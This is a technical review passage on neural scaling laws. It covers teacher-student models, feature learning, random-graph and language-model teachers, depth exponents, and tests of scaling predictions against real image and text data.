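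To find the exponent for model size, Worschech and Rosenow gave a linear student only the N strongest of the L input directions. Its final loss is proportional to N^(−a) − L^(−a). The first term alone would give α_N = a, but the second matters unless N is much smaller than L. With a = 1 and L = 256, increasing N from 50 to 200 cuts the loss by a factor of 15, whereas a pure power law would cut it by a factor of 4.

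Simulations of 40-neuron students with a smooth activation function followed the predicted slopes in time for five values of a between 0.5 and 1.5. The predictions for these students come from linearising the equations around the perfect solution with a small learning rate, so the simulations also tested that approximation. A separate test used CIFAR-5M images as inputs and a teacher to generate the labels. Given the measured spectrum, the theory matched the loss curves of linear students, even though pixel values are not normally distributed. This supports the theory's treatment of the inputs, but the labels were artificial, as in the MNIST experiment of Bahri and colleagues.

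### When feature learning raises the exponent

In Worschech and Rosenow's networks, the hidden weights change a great deal, but the exponent in time is the same as for a linear student. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, derive a condition under which the exponent increases. Their student is a two-layer linear network acting on the features of a wide network at initialisation. Training can increase the size of useful features, so the network learns them faster.

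Let r = a/q be the exponent in training time for a student with fixed features. If r is above 1, the weights that represent the teacher have a finite total size. The features grow by a limited amount, which lowers the loss curve without changing its slope. If r is below 1, the total size is infinite, and the features keep growing for as long as training continues. Bordelon and colleagues show that if the loss falls as t^(−χ), learning speeds up by a factor proportional to t^(1−χ). Training for a time t then achieves as much as training with fixed features for a time of about t^(2−χ). The loss must therefore satisfy

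t^(−χ) = t^(−r(2−χ)), which gives χ = 2r/(1 + r).

An exponent of 0.1 becomes 0.18, and an exponent of 0.5 becomes 0.67. The exponent approaches double its original value for the hardest tasks and does not change at r = 1. When the teacher weights are equal, r = a/(1 + a), which is always below 1.

They tested the formula on ordinary nonlinear networks, which it was not designed to describe and which can create features that the model excludes. Networks with four layers of 512 units learned functions on a circle made of waves, where the k-th wave had an amplitude of k^(−b). A ReLU network has r = b − 1/2 on this task, so the theory predicts that feature learning raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.67 at b = 1 and does not change it at b = 1.5 or above. The measured exponents matched the predictions for various values of b and for other activation functions. The formula also matched the results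 on an enlarged version of MNIST. On CIFAR-5M, networks with strong feature learning followed the formula at first and then improved faster than predicted.

Worschech and Rosenow's networks with the smooth erf activation are harder to fit into this picture, because their exponent did not rise even though r is below 1. The output weights were fixed, which stops the network from amplifying its features, but this does not seem to be the reason. When Worschech and Rosenow also trained these weights, the exponent rose for ReLU but stayed the same for erf. Movement of the hidden weights is therefore not enough to raise the exponent.

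For a teacher whose k-th feature contributes variance k^(−2), which corresponds to a = 1 or b = 1, the theories compare as follows:

| How the student learns | α_N | Exponent in training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features, equal teacher weights | 1 | 1/2 |
| Growing features (Bordelon and colleagues) | 1 | 2/3 |
| One neuron at a time, fixed learning rate (Ren and colleagues) | 1 | 1 |

The exponent in training steps reflects how a student learns. The optimiser can also change it, as Lavie and colleagues found for updates of constant length. In all three models, α_N depends only on how the teacher's variance is spread over its features, because a student of size N can represent about N of them.

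In Bordelon and colleagues' model, this result follows from the construction. They restrict the student to combinations of its N initial features, because otherwise a student with a single feature could fit the entire teacher. Real networks don't have this restriction, and on sums of smaller teachers, for example, Sharma and Kaplan's students had a much larger exponent than a kernel student would have. Feature learning can therefore raise the model-size exponent when the teacher has structure that the initial features don't reflect, and a theory that fixes the features in advance can't predict by how much.

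## Random graphs and language models as teachers

The teachers in power-law theories map each input to one output. A language model instead learns to predict each token in a text, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. A teacher-student experiment on this task needs a teacher that can generate unlimited tokens. Barkeshli and colleagues used random walks on graphs and small language models as teachers. Their students were transformers, the standard architecture for language models, in which each layer combines information from earlier tokens and then transforms the result.

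### Random walks on graphs

The simplest teacher of this kind is a bigram model, in which the next token depends only on the current one. It is a table of probabilities p(u|v) that token u follows token v. A random walk on a graph is equivalent. Each node is a token, and a walker at node v moves to a neighbouring node u with probability proportional to the weight of the edge between them.

Barkeshli and colleagues' main graph is an Erdős–Rényi graph, with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges placed at random. A node has 13 neighbours on average, and the walker chooses each of them with equal probability. Nothing in these data follows a power law. The number of neighbours stays close to its average, and the correlation between steps of the walk decays exponentially with the distance between them. The next step from a node with k neighbours has entropy log k, and the irreducible loss is the average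 of this entropy, about 2.6 for this graph.

The students were two-layer transformers of various widths, trained on walks of 50 steps in fresh batches of 100. Barkeshli and colleagues tried 14 learning rates and three seeds for each setting and kept the lowest loss. They fitted this loss with a power law plus a constant, as a function of N at each dataset size and of D at each model size. The exponents averaged α_N = 1.03 and α_D = 0.75. D is the number of tokens in a single pass, so a student with more data also trains for more steps, and α_D reflects the effects of both.

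### The counting baseline

A student could learn the walk simply by counting how often each node follows each other node. Estimating a probability distribution over k options from n samples costs an excess cross-entropy of about (k − 1)/(2n). In a walk of D steps, node v appears about p(v)D times, where p(v) is the share of time the walker spends there. Averaging over nodes cancels p(v):

Σ_v p(v) · (k_v − 1) / (2p(v)D) = (2E − V) / (2D),

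for E edges and V nodes. On the main graph the excess loss is about 49,000/D, or 0.005 after 10 million tokens. Counting therefore has α_D = 1 on any graph, as in the variance-limited regime.

The transformers improved more slowly than counting: with an exponent of 0.75, ten times as much data cuts their excess loss by a factor of 5.6, compared with 10 for counting. Counting is not the best method, because it ignores that all steps from a node are equally likely. A student that assumed this would have no excess loss after seeing each edge once, which takes about 1.3 million steps. The data therefore do not explain the lower exponent. The limited number of training steps is a likelier cause, and Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that training for several passes might raise α_D.

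Unfinished training may also explain α_N. The main graph has about 107,000 transition probabilities, counting both directions along each edge. On this graph, even the study's narrowest students, which were 128 units wide, had about a million parameters in their token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens). They had ample room to store the probabilities, although a narrow student also has to compute its scores for all 8,192 possible next nodes from only 128 numbers. Barkeshli and colleagues think small models often fall short because they are hard to train, not because they can't represent the answer. They add that using the best possible optimiser at every size might remove the power law in N. If so, their α_N measures optimisation error, whereas the 4/d theory describes architecture error.

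Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, solved a case in which only width matters. Their student predicts the next token from fixed random embeddings of width m, and they compute exactly the weights that minimize its squared error. If all V tokens are equally frequent and data are plentiful, their formula gives an excess loss proportional to 1 − m/V, which falls linearly to zero as m grows instead of following a power law. With 8,192 tokens, a student of width 128 would still have 98% of the excess loss at width zero, and one of width 4,096 would have half. The nodes of an Erdős–Rényi graph are nearly equally frequent, so limited width with fixed embeddings doesn't explain the power law seen in transformers, and their trained embeddings or cross-entropy loss must be involved.

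### How the exponents depend on the graph

Barkeshli and colleagues repeated the experiment on other graphs. In some, they gave the edges random weights so that the step probabilities fall exponentially from most to least likely. They also built a scale-free graph, in which the number of nodes with k neighbours falls as k^(−3), so the data from that graph do contain a power law. The ± values in the table are standard deviations across the separate fits.

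| Graph | Edge weights | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nodes, 5,000 edges | equal | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.68 ± 0.02 |
| 8,192 nodes, 53,292 edges | equal | 1.03 ± 0.13 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
| 8,192 nodes, 53,292 edges | random | 0.93 ± 0.08 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| Scale-free, 8,192 nodes, 49,131 edges | equal | 0.82 ± 0.13 | 0.74 ± 0.03 |
| 50,000 nodes, 2 million edges | equal | 2.44 ± 0.35 | 1.36 ± 0.24 |
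| 50,000 nodes, 2 million edges | random | 2.17 ± 0.53 | 0.85 ± 0.15 |

Adding a power law to the graph had little effect on α_N. The exponent varied much more with graph size, from 0.67 to 2.44. The largest graph is also denser, with about 80 neighbours per node instead of 10 to 13, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of size and density.

These shifts make it doubtful that the measured exponents would hold at larger scales. The table of probabilities is finite, so a large enough student could store all of it, and the power law in N must eventually end. An α_D of 1.36 implies faster improvement with data than estimating the probabilities by counting, which is possible only if the student exploits some regularity or the slope is temporary. On the largest graph with equal weights, an exponential also came closest to fitting the model-size curves as well as a power law did. The random-graph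 results depended on careful searches over learning rates, while the results for real text appeared more robust.

### From bigrams to real text

Barkeshli and colleagues then used a series of teachers that were steadily more like natural language. They built a bigram model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens from 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web pages. They kept the 33 million token pairs that appeared more than five times. Next, they trained transformers of one, two and four layers, each 4,096 units wide, on the same text and sampled new sequences from them, and finally they used real text. The students were again two-layer transformers with a context length of 50 tokens.

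| Source of the sequences | Estimated loss floor | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 5.40 | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |
| One-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.06 |
| Two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.05 |
| Real text | 3.18 | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 0.41 ± 0.09 |

The estimated floor falls as the context becomes more useful for predicting the next token. Barkeshli and colleagues report nearly identical results for the two-layer and four-layer teachers, but don't show those for the four-layer one. They suspect that a two-layer student can't distinguish the two teachers. Training four-layer students on both teachers would test this, but they trained four-layer students only on real text, where α_N was again 0.51.

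The paper describes a steady fall in α_N while α_D stays near 0.5. In the table, nearly all of the fall in α_N comes from the first change of teacher, when the next token starts to depend on more than the current one. Halving the excess loss takes twice as many parameters with the bigram teacher and four times as many with the two-layer teacher or real text. The change in α_N from the one-layer teacher to real text is smaller than the scatter. α_D also drifts down, from 0.55 to 0.41.

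All these students used μP. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained on real text with the standard parameterisation, they found α_N = 0.35 and α_D = 0.51. Those values fit their description better, but the runs also used a longer context and larger batches, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. The two values of α_N for real text differ by 0.15, about three times the difference between the one-layer teacher and real text. Training choices can therefore matter as much as the complexity of the data.

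The language-model teachers are also smaller than usual relative to the students. Some students in the study were as wide as the teachers, and a two-layer student of that width could in principle copy a one-layer or two-layer teacher exactly. As with random networks, the slope could steepen as the students approach the teacher's size. A wider teacher would reduce this risk, and sampling from it would still take little compute compared with training.

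### Consequences for theories based on power-law data

The random-walk results refute the claim that a loss can follow a power law only if the data do, but not the calculations behind the power-law theories. Maloney and colleagues had shown that a linear student has no power-law loss when all the features vary equally, and Enoch and Dohmatob's result for equal frequencies agrees. Unlike these students, a transformer learns its features. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might develop in its internal activations, but they did not measure this. If such power laws do develop, the linear theories might still apply, with the spectrum of the learned features in place of that of the data.

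The random walks also don't show where the exponents of real text come from. Text contains many power laws, including the one in its word frequencies, and these could still determine the exponents. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), for example, predicts α_D from two such laws. The random walks show only that a power law in the loss does not imply one in the data. They are also a problem for explanations based on dimension, since a sequence of discrete tokens has no obvious data manifold.

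Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go much further. They argue that general mechanisms fix the exponents of large language models, that the data change only the coefficients, and that the loss falls in inverse proportion to both width and depth. The series of language teachers tests the claim about width. All the students had two layers and the same vocabulary, so the number of parameters depended on width in the same way for every teacher. If the excess loss always fell as 1/width, α_N would be about the same for every teacher, but it dropped from 0.98 to 0.50 across the series. Liu and Gore limit their claim to large, well-trained models whose next-token probabilities are concentrated on a few options. The students here were shallow, and the bigram teacher's probabilities are spread widely, so the experiments show that the data affect the exponent at least outside those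 limits.

### Using the depth exponent to identify a mechanism

Teachers can also help explain what a language model's layers do. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) trained students on teachers whose layers worked in a known way, measured how the loss L depended on the number of layers ℓ, and compared the result with language models. The depth exponent is α_ℓ in L = c · ℓ^(−α_ℓ) + constant.

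The teachers and students were residual networks, in which each layer adds an update to a list of numbers called the hidden state, as in transformers. The teachers had 128 layers, and the students had 6 to 48. Both had hidden states of 32 numbers, so only depth limited the students. Each network output a probability distribution over 128 options.

In one set of teachers, all layers had the same weights. These tied weights move the hidden state along a smooth path, which the student can approximate in ℓ steps, like drawing a curve with short straight lines. Each step has an error of about 1/ℓ². If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and add up to √ℓ/ℓ² = ℓ^(−3/2). The loss is quadratic in the final error, so it falls as ℓ^(−3). If the errors all pointed the same way, the loss would fall as ℓ^(−2).

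In the other teachers, every layer has independent random weights, so the hidden state moves in a random walk and the student has no smooth path to follow. Liu and colleagues propose that each student layer makes a rough estimate of the teacher's whole transformation, and the network averages these estimates. The average of ℓ independent estimates has an error proportional to ℓ^(−1/2), so the loss falls as 1/ℓ.

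The experiments agreed with both predictions. After long training, α_ℓ was close to 3 for tied teachers and close to 1 for independent ones. Liu and colleagues also replaced each student layer with a two-part step, as in more accurate methods for solving differential equations. This raised α_ℓ to about 4 for tied teachers but left it near 1 for independent ones.

To compare these values with those of language models, they fitted 203 training runs from the Chinchilla study with separate terms for width, depth and data. The depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3. They concluded that most layers of a language model probably reduce error by averaging and don't follow a smooth path.

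### Does an exponent of 1 imply averaging?

Tied teachers can also produce an exponent of 1. Early in training, each student layer's error is still a fixed fraction of its step, which is about 1/ℓ. Independent errors of this size add up to ℓ^(−1/2), which gives a loss proportional to 1/ℓ. In the experiments, α_ℓ for tied teachers started near 1 and rose to 3 as training converged.

Convergence was much slower when the teacher's output was peaked, with most of the probability on a few options. Liu and colleagues controlled how peaked it was by dividing the teacher's logits by a temperature, where a lower temperature gives a more peaked output. At low temperatures, α_ℓ was still near 1 after 40,000 steps. It rose with further training at every temperature, but runs at the lowest temperatures needed far more steps than the computing budget allowed.

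Language models also learn peaked distributions. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the slow convergence with a simpler teacher, a single layer of random weights followed by softmax. The student soon finds roughly the right directions for its weights and then has to increase their size, β. It is wrong mainly on inputs where the two highest logits are nearly tied, and the share of such inputs shrinks as 1/β, so the loss is proportional to 1/β. The gradient is then proportional to 1/β², so β grows as t^(1/3) after t steps and the loss falls as t^(−1/3). This is another case where the loss follows a power law without needing one in the data. With flat teacher distributions, the loss falls roughly exponentially instead.

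When Liu and Gore fitted this exponent freely to four Pythia language models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. Language models therefore seem to be in the regime where tied teachers also gave a depth exponent of 1. At an exponent of 1/3, halving the part of the loss due to unfinished training takes eight times as many steps.

Liu and colleagues respond that their Chinchilla fit has a separate term for the amount of data, so the depth term describes what remains after training. This works only if the effects of data and depth are additive. In their own experiments with tied teachers, unfinished training caused an error that depended on both the number of steps and the number of layers, shrinking as either increased. The fitted formula has no such term, so its depth term would probably include part of this error. Fitting the depth exponent separately at increasing amounts of data would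 show whether it rises.

The Chinchilla runs are also poorly suited to separating the effects of depth and width, because the deeper models were wider too. Depth grew roughly as width to the power 0.67, so the fitted depth term scales as width to the power −0.80 and the width term as width to the power −0.98, which are hard to tell apart. Liu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.3 for the depth exponent, but their bootstrap gives a standard deviation of only 0.02, with a mean of 1.01. Refitting with the depth exponent fixed at 3 would show how much worse that value fits.

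Other evidence comes from the hidden states. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the middle layers made similar small updates for 99.6% of tokens, and successive updates were nearly at right angles. On a smooth path, they would point in similar directions. The students of independent teachers showed the same pattern. But successive updates were also far from parallel in students of tied teachers, so the difference is one of degree. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* offers another explanation for the small updates. Most language models normalise the hidden state before each layer. According to the paper, this design weakens deep layers, so they pass their input through almost unchanged.

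The model-size exponent α_N is also inconclusive. In the Chinchilla models, N grows roughly as width to the power 2.67. If the depth term falls so quickly that only width matters, α_N is 1/2.67 = 0.37. If both terms fall with an exponent of 1, α_N lies between 0.25 and 0.37, depending on their relative size. The joint formula fitted to the Chinchilla data gives 0.35, which is compatible with both cases. A better test would vary depth at a fixed width and repeat the measurement with longer training.

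## Carrying results over to real data

A teacher-student result carries over to real images or text if the property that sets the exponent in the artificial task also sets it in the real one. Researchers have looked for evidence by comparing the dimension of real data with the exponent, and by checking whether real labels depend on a network's features in the same way a teacher's labels do. They have also put measurements from real data into the theory in place of the values an experimenter would choose.

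The variance-limited exponent of 1 needs the least checking, because it doesn't depend on the data, and Bahri and colleagues found it on several image datasets. Resolution-limited exponents depend on the data, and the evidence for them is mixed.

### Does the measured dimension predict the exponent?

Sharma and Kaplan found the best agreement on CIFAR-10, where the dimension measured inside the networks matched 4/α_N quite well. They varied the width of a small convolutional network from a TensorFlow tutorial to get models with about 5,400 to 70,000 parameters. They trained each size 40 times and averaged the logarithms of the losses.

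The published exponent of about 0.5 and dimension of about 8 for stronger networks also agree, although the exponent describes the error rate instead of the loss, and the two values come from different networks. The agreement depends on measuring the dimension inside a trained classifier, because the much larger dimension that Spigler and colleagues estimated from the images themselves would predict too small an exponent. An experimenter therefore has to train a network before predicting how such networks scale.

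The power laws were less clear on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Overfitting may explain this for the first two datasets but is a less likely explanation for SVHN, which has 604,000 training images.

Bahri and colleagues tested the prediction for dataset size with a small convolutional network and a Wide ResNet, a much larger image classifier. The results matched the prediction less clearly than they had with random teachers.

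When they merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader groups, the loss changed but the exponent did not change visibly. They conclude that the network mostly learns the structure of the images, whatever the classification task. This is hard to reconcile with Sharma and Kaplan's definition of the data manifold, which includes only the features that the task needs. By that definition, merging classes should lower the manifold's dimension and raise the exponent, because the network can ignore more detail.

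Adding random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 strongly affected the exponent. Noise spreads the images into new directions, so a theory based on dimension would predict a change. But noise also hides information about the correct class, which raises the irreducible loss and distorts the fitted slope. A teacher-student experiment could separate the two effects, because the teacher's labels can stay exact while the inputs spread into more directions.

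The largest discrepancy between 4/d and the measured exponent is in language. Sharma and Kaplan passed text through a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and measured the dimension of its activations, using the last token of each of 10,000 passages. Beyond the first layer, the dimension was above 90, while the measured exponent α_N of 0.076 gives 4/α_N of about 53. This is consistent with the bound α_N ≥ 4/d, but the two sides are far from equal. If the exponent were 4/90, halving the loss would take about 6 million times as many parameters, instead of about 9,000 times.

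The activations of the first attention layer had a dimension between 50 and 80, which would have agreed much better. Sharma and Kaplan rejected this value because those activations don't yet contain everything the model uses to predict the next token. They were right to reject it, since an experimenter who can choose among many layers will usually find one that matches.

The real discrepancy is probably larger than the measured one. The estimators usually give values that are too low in high dimensions, and fitting a constant for the irreducible loss would raise the exponent and so lower 4/α_N. Sharma and Kaplan suggest several possible causes, including special structure in the data and the way the transformer adds the outputs of many layers, which could mix several data manifolds.

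Another measurement, using 1,024 tokens from a single passage, gave a dimension of about 7. Text therefore seems to vary in few directions within a passage and in many between passages, so no single value of d describes it.

Some researchers instead infer the dimension from the exponent. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* uses d = 2/α_N to get a dimension of 26 from the early language-model exponent of 0.076 and about 5.7 from the Chinchilla study. The paper attributes the larger value to undertrained large models. These estimates can't test the theory, because any exponent corresponds to some dimension. They differ by a factor of more than four, which shows how much such estimates depend on how the models were trained.

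An independent estimate needs a second measurement. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) measures the dimension of language models' internal activations layer by layer on three collections of text, and fits the scaling separately. The scaling parameter fitted from model size did not exactly match the one fitted from dataset size. According to the paper, this is expected because the two kinds of scaling reflect different parts of the error, but having two values lets researchers choose whichever agrees better with the measured dimension.

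### Do real labels resemble a teacher's?

The exponent depends on how the labels vary with the inputs, as well as on the inputs' dimension or spectrum. For a linear student on fixed features, each feature's eigenvalue λ_i and its coefficient ω_i in the labels determine the loss. With a random linear teacher, whose coefficients are all of similar size, eigenvalues proportional to i^(−(1+a)) give α_D = a.

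Real labels may depend more heavily on the weak features. Suppose that ω_i² grows as i^c, with c smaller than a. The i-th feature then contributes a variance proportional to i^(−(1+a−c)), and summing over the features the student has not learned gives

α_D = a − c.

With a = 0.5, a random teacher's labels give an exponent of 0.5, and halving the loss takes 4 times as much data. With the same inputs but c = 0.3, the exponent is 0.2, and halving the loss takes 32 times as much data.

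Bahri and colleagues measured how the loss of a linear student on CIFAR-10 images fell with dataset size, using either labels from a random teacher or the real labels. They did this with features from three infinitely wide, untrained networks and from a trained Wide ResNet. The loss fell faster with the teacher's labels for all four sets of features.

The teacher's coefficients were about equal across features, as expected. The real labels' coefficients were roughly equal only for the trained features and for one untrained convolutional network, Myrtle-10, which performs well for a method with fixed features. For the other two untrained networks, the coefficients varied systematically, so an experiment with a random teacher would have overestimated the exponent.

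The result for the trained network is partly circular, because training had already adapted its features to the CIFAR-10 labels. Myrtle-10 provides better evidence because its features did not depend on any labels. But with both sets of features, the real labels had a smaller exponent than the teacher's. A slope in the coefficients that is hard to see on a plot could cause this, as could a part of the real labels that no combination of the features can reproduce.

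Ordinary networks trained from scratch on the real labels had much larger exponents than linear students with fixed features. Feature learning may therefore produce features over which real labels are spread more evenly. If so, a random teacher resembles the real task more closely when the inputs are a trained network's features than when they are raw images.

One property of linear students, the symmetry between parameters and data, carries over to real labels. Bahri and colleagues classified CIFAR-10 images using features from an EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The curve of loss against the number of features coincided with the curve of loss against the number of examples, as the symmetry predicts.

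### Real images with a teacher's labels

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, combined real images with artificial labels. He split CIFAR-10 into two sets, trained a small Wide ResNet on the first, and used it as a teacher to label the second. He then trained students on subsets of the relabelled images. The largest student was eight times as wide as the teacher, with 64 times as many parameters, so it could in principle copy the teacher exactly. The labels contained no noise because the teacher always gives the same image the same label.

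Rosenfeld wanted to find out why scaling curves usually follow a power law and then plateau. A student can have error because it is too small to represent the true function, because many functions fit the limited data, or because training fails to fit the data. Noise can also set a minimum error. His set-up has no noise, and its larger students are big enough to represent the true function.

The curves nevertheless looked like those for the original labels, and the same formula fitted them. The error fell as a power law in the amount of data, both for students smaller than the teacher and for larger ones. It then levelled off as students and datasets grew. With increasing student size, it levelled off before the students were as large as the teacher.

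Rosenfeld attributes the power law to the limited data and the plateau to a failure of training. The first explanation is convincing. He points out that a perfect learner would reach zero error at some finite number of examples, but this experiment could not have come close to that number, because a Wide ResNet of the teacher's size has roughly 10 million weights and CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images.

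The explanation of the plateau is less certain. When the dataset is fixed, the loss normally plateaus as the student grows, because the data limit it. A plateau as the dataset grows, for students larger than the teacher, is harder to explain without a failure of training. Retuning the learning rate at every size would test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that a plateau on real data does not prove there is irreducible noise. A constant fitted to real losses may instead reflect the limits of the training procedure.

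A teacher's labels can also mislead comparisons between training methods. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) compares backpropagation with a form of Forward-Forward training, in which each layer learns from its own local objective. On a teacher-student task with 10 classes, Forward-Forward was 0.84 percentage points more accurate, and its advantage grew with the number of classes, reaching 2 points at 50. On CIFAR-10, which also has 10 classes, it was 2.42 points less accurate, and on CIFAR-100 it was 5.89 points less accurate.

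The paper's explanation is that extra classes mainly add outputs in the artificial task, while in CIFAR-100 they also require the network to distinguish similar objects. To test this, the paper compared the 100 fine classes of CIFAR-100 with its 20 coarse ones, using the same images. The deficit was 11.35 points for the fine classes and 7.99 points for the coarse ones. However, neither run had converged, and longer training changed the deficit for the fine classes by 5.42 points, more than the difference between the two deficits.

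### Predicting exponents from measurements on real data

Another approach is to measure the quantities in the theory on real data, instead of assuming that the data resemble a random teacher. For kernel students, measuring the dimension d is not enough, because the exponent for a matched student is h_T/d, which also depends on the smoothness of the true function. Nobody can directly measure the smoothness of a function that says whether a picture shows a cat.

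Spigler and colleagues first measured how kernel methods scale on real images. They reduced each dataset to two classes, odd and even digits for MNIST and two groups of five classes for CIFAR-10. The exponents were about 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, and almost the same for Laplace and Gaussian kernels.

If d is the number of pixels, the function would need about 150 derivatives to produce these exponents on either dataset, which is implausible. With the effective dimensions, three derivatives are enough for MNIST (d = 15) and about two for CIFAR-10 (d = 35). This makes the theory believable but doesn't test it, because the smoothness is inferred from the exponent it is supposed to explain.

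To make an actual prediction, they measured how the real labels are spread over the kernel's features:

1. Compute the student's kernel for every pair of images in a large sample, which gives a square matrix.
2. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix and list them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.
3. Project the labels onto each eigenvector. The square of the result is the variance that this feature contributes to the labels.
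4. Assume that D examples teach the student the first D features. The loss is then the sum of the contributions of all the others.

The contributions fell as k^(−1.36) for MNIST and k^(−1.07) for CIFAR-10, so the predicted exponents are 0.36 and 0.07, close to the measured values. A Laplace random field with the same effective dimensions would have predicted 0.07 and 0.03, so measuring the labels improved the predictions.

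The predicted and measured exponents agree better for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, the predicted exponent implies that halving the loss takes 6.9 times as much data, and the measured one implies 5.7 times. For CIFAR-10, they imply about 20,000 and 1,000 times as much, because small absolute errors matter a great deal when an exponent is close to zero. The method needs a sample larger than any training set whose loss it predicts. It also works only for students with fixed features, as the faster improvement of ordinary networks on CIFAR-5M shows.

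### Replacing the images with a normal distribution

*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) predicts whole learning curves instead of exponents. In its model, the teacher and the student each have their own set of features, and all the features are jointly normal. The model can be solved exactly for large systems, so it only has to be matched to a real dataset.

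For ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, the match requires measuring the covariance of the student's features, the average squared label, and the average product of the label and each feature. The teacher's features are not needed. Many linear teachers reproduce all the labels in a dataset, and Loureiro and colleagues prove that they all lead to the same predicted curve.

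They tested the model on Fashion-MNIST, where the task was to distinguish clothes worn above the waist from those worn below it. The features came from a network with 2,352 hidden units at various stages of training. The predicted test errors closely matched the measured ones at every stage, including at the sharp peak where the features could only just fit every label. The model also worked on MNIST with several kinds of untrained features.

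Images are not normally distributed, so the success needs an explanation. The average squared error between label y and prediction ŷ is

E[(y − ŷ)²] = E[y²] + E[ŷ²] − 2E[yŷ].

The three terms on the right are averages of products of two quantities, and a linear student's predictions are weighted sums of features, so the error depends on the true distribution only through variances and covariances. The training data also affect the error only through their sample covariances, which behave similarly for many distributions when the system is large. A normal distribution with the same covariances as the images is therefore a good substitute for them.

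The argument doesn't apply to other measures of error. Loureiro and colleagues used the same set-up to predict the share of misclassified images, and the prediction did not match the experiments. The set-up also failed for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, on real CIFAR-10 images. This matters for scaling laws because most real experiments use cross-entropy.

Like Spigler and colleagues, they estimated the quantities in their model from the full dataset, so the result describes how smaller samples behave and does not forecast larger ones. It is still strong evidence that a teacher-student model can match real data quantitatively when the outcome depends on only a few statistics and the experimenter measures them.

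### Predicting language exponents from text

The 2026 theory of Cagnetta and colleagues predicts α_D for language models from two statistics of the text, without an artificial teacher. It starts from the idea that a model trained on more data can use more of the preceding text.

The first statistic describes how strongly tokens at a distance n are related. Cagnetta and colleagues count how often each pair of tokens occurs n positions apart, compared with how often it would occur by chance. The strength of the strongest such pattern falls as n^(−β). In a sample of D tokens, the counts contain random errors proportional to D^(−1/2), so the model can detect the pattern only if n^(−β) is larger than D^(−1/2). The longest usable context is therefore

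n*(D) ∝ D^(1/(2β)).

The second statistic describes how much a longer context helps. The entropy of the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its limit as n^(−γ). If a model makes nearly full use of the context it can detect, its loss above the limit is proportional to n*(D)^(−γ), which gives

α_D = γ/(2β).

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
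| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α_D | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Growth in data to halve the loss above the limit | 42× | 136× |

TinyStories is a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles. On TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes 3.4 times as much data and lowers the excess loss by 20%.

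Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on TinyStories and WikiText, and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories. The slopes of the loss curves were consistent with the predictions. The uncertainty is still large for WikiText, where the range of predicted exponents means that halving the excess loss could take 65 to 390 times as much data.

A more detailed test measured the loss separately for each context length n. According to the theory, the curves for different n should coincide once the loss is multiplied by n^γ and the dataset size is divided by n^(2β), and they did. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a match between two exponents, since an exponent of 0.185 would also follow from 4/d with d = 22. The study also checked the assumption that models quickly learn to use the context they can detect. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the remaining error fell faster with data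 than the overall loss, as the theory requires.

The measurements depend partly on neural networks. Counting can't provide the entropy for long contexts, because almost every long sequence of tokens occurs only once. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore estimated γ from the losses of trained language models. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. However, they fitted γ to the raw loss without subtracting the entropy that remains with unlimited context. If that entropy is substantial, their estimate of γ is too low, just as an unsubtracted loss floor lowers a fitted exponent.

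The prediction also seems to conflict with the α_D of 0.41 that Barkeshli and colleagues measured on web text, but the two exponents probably describe different parts of the learning process. The theory stops applying when the usable context is as long as the model's context, and their students had a context of only 50 tokens. They also fitted a constant for the loss floor, while the theory describes the approach to a different limit.

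In the experiments, the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens. Current language models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of more than 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism operates at that scale. On WikiText, the correlations changed slope at about 32 tokens, so an exponent measured over short distances may not hold over long ones.

### What unlimited samples leave out

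A teacher can label as many inputs as an experiment needs, but more samples from the same teacher don't make the task more realistic.

An experimenter can add a known amount of noise to a teacher's labels. In real data, the amount is unknown and varies between inputs, because only some photographs are ambiguous. Noise also changes the exponent, as in the classical rate of 4/(4 + d) for noisy labels. The effect of noise appears in Loureiro and colleagues' results when the training sample approaches the full dataset. Their model assumes a linear teacher that reproduces every label, so a student with enough data can recover the teacher and reach zero test error. On real images the test error stays above zero, so the prediction diverges from the measurements.

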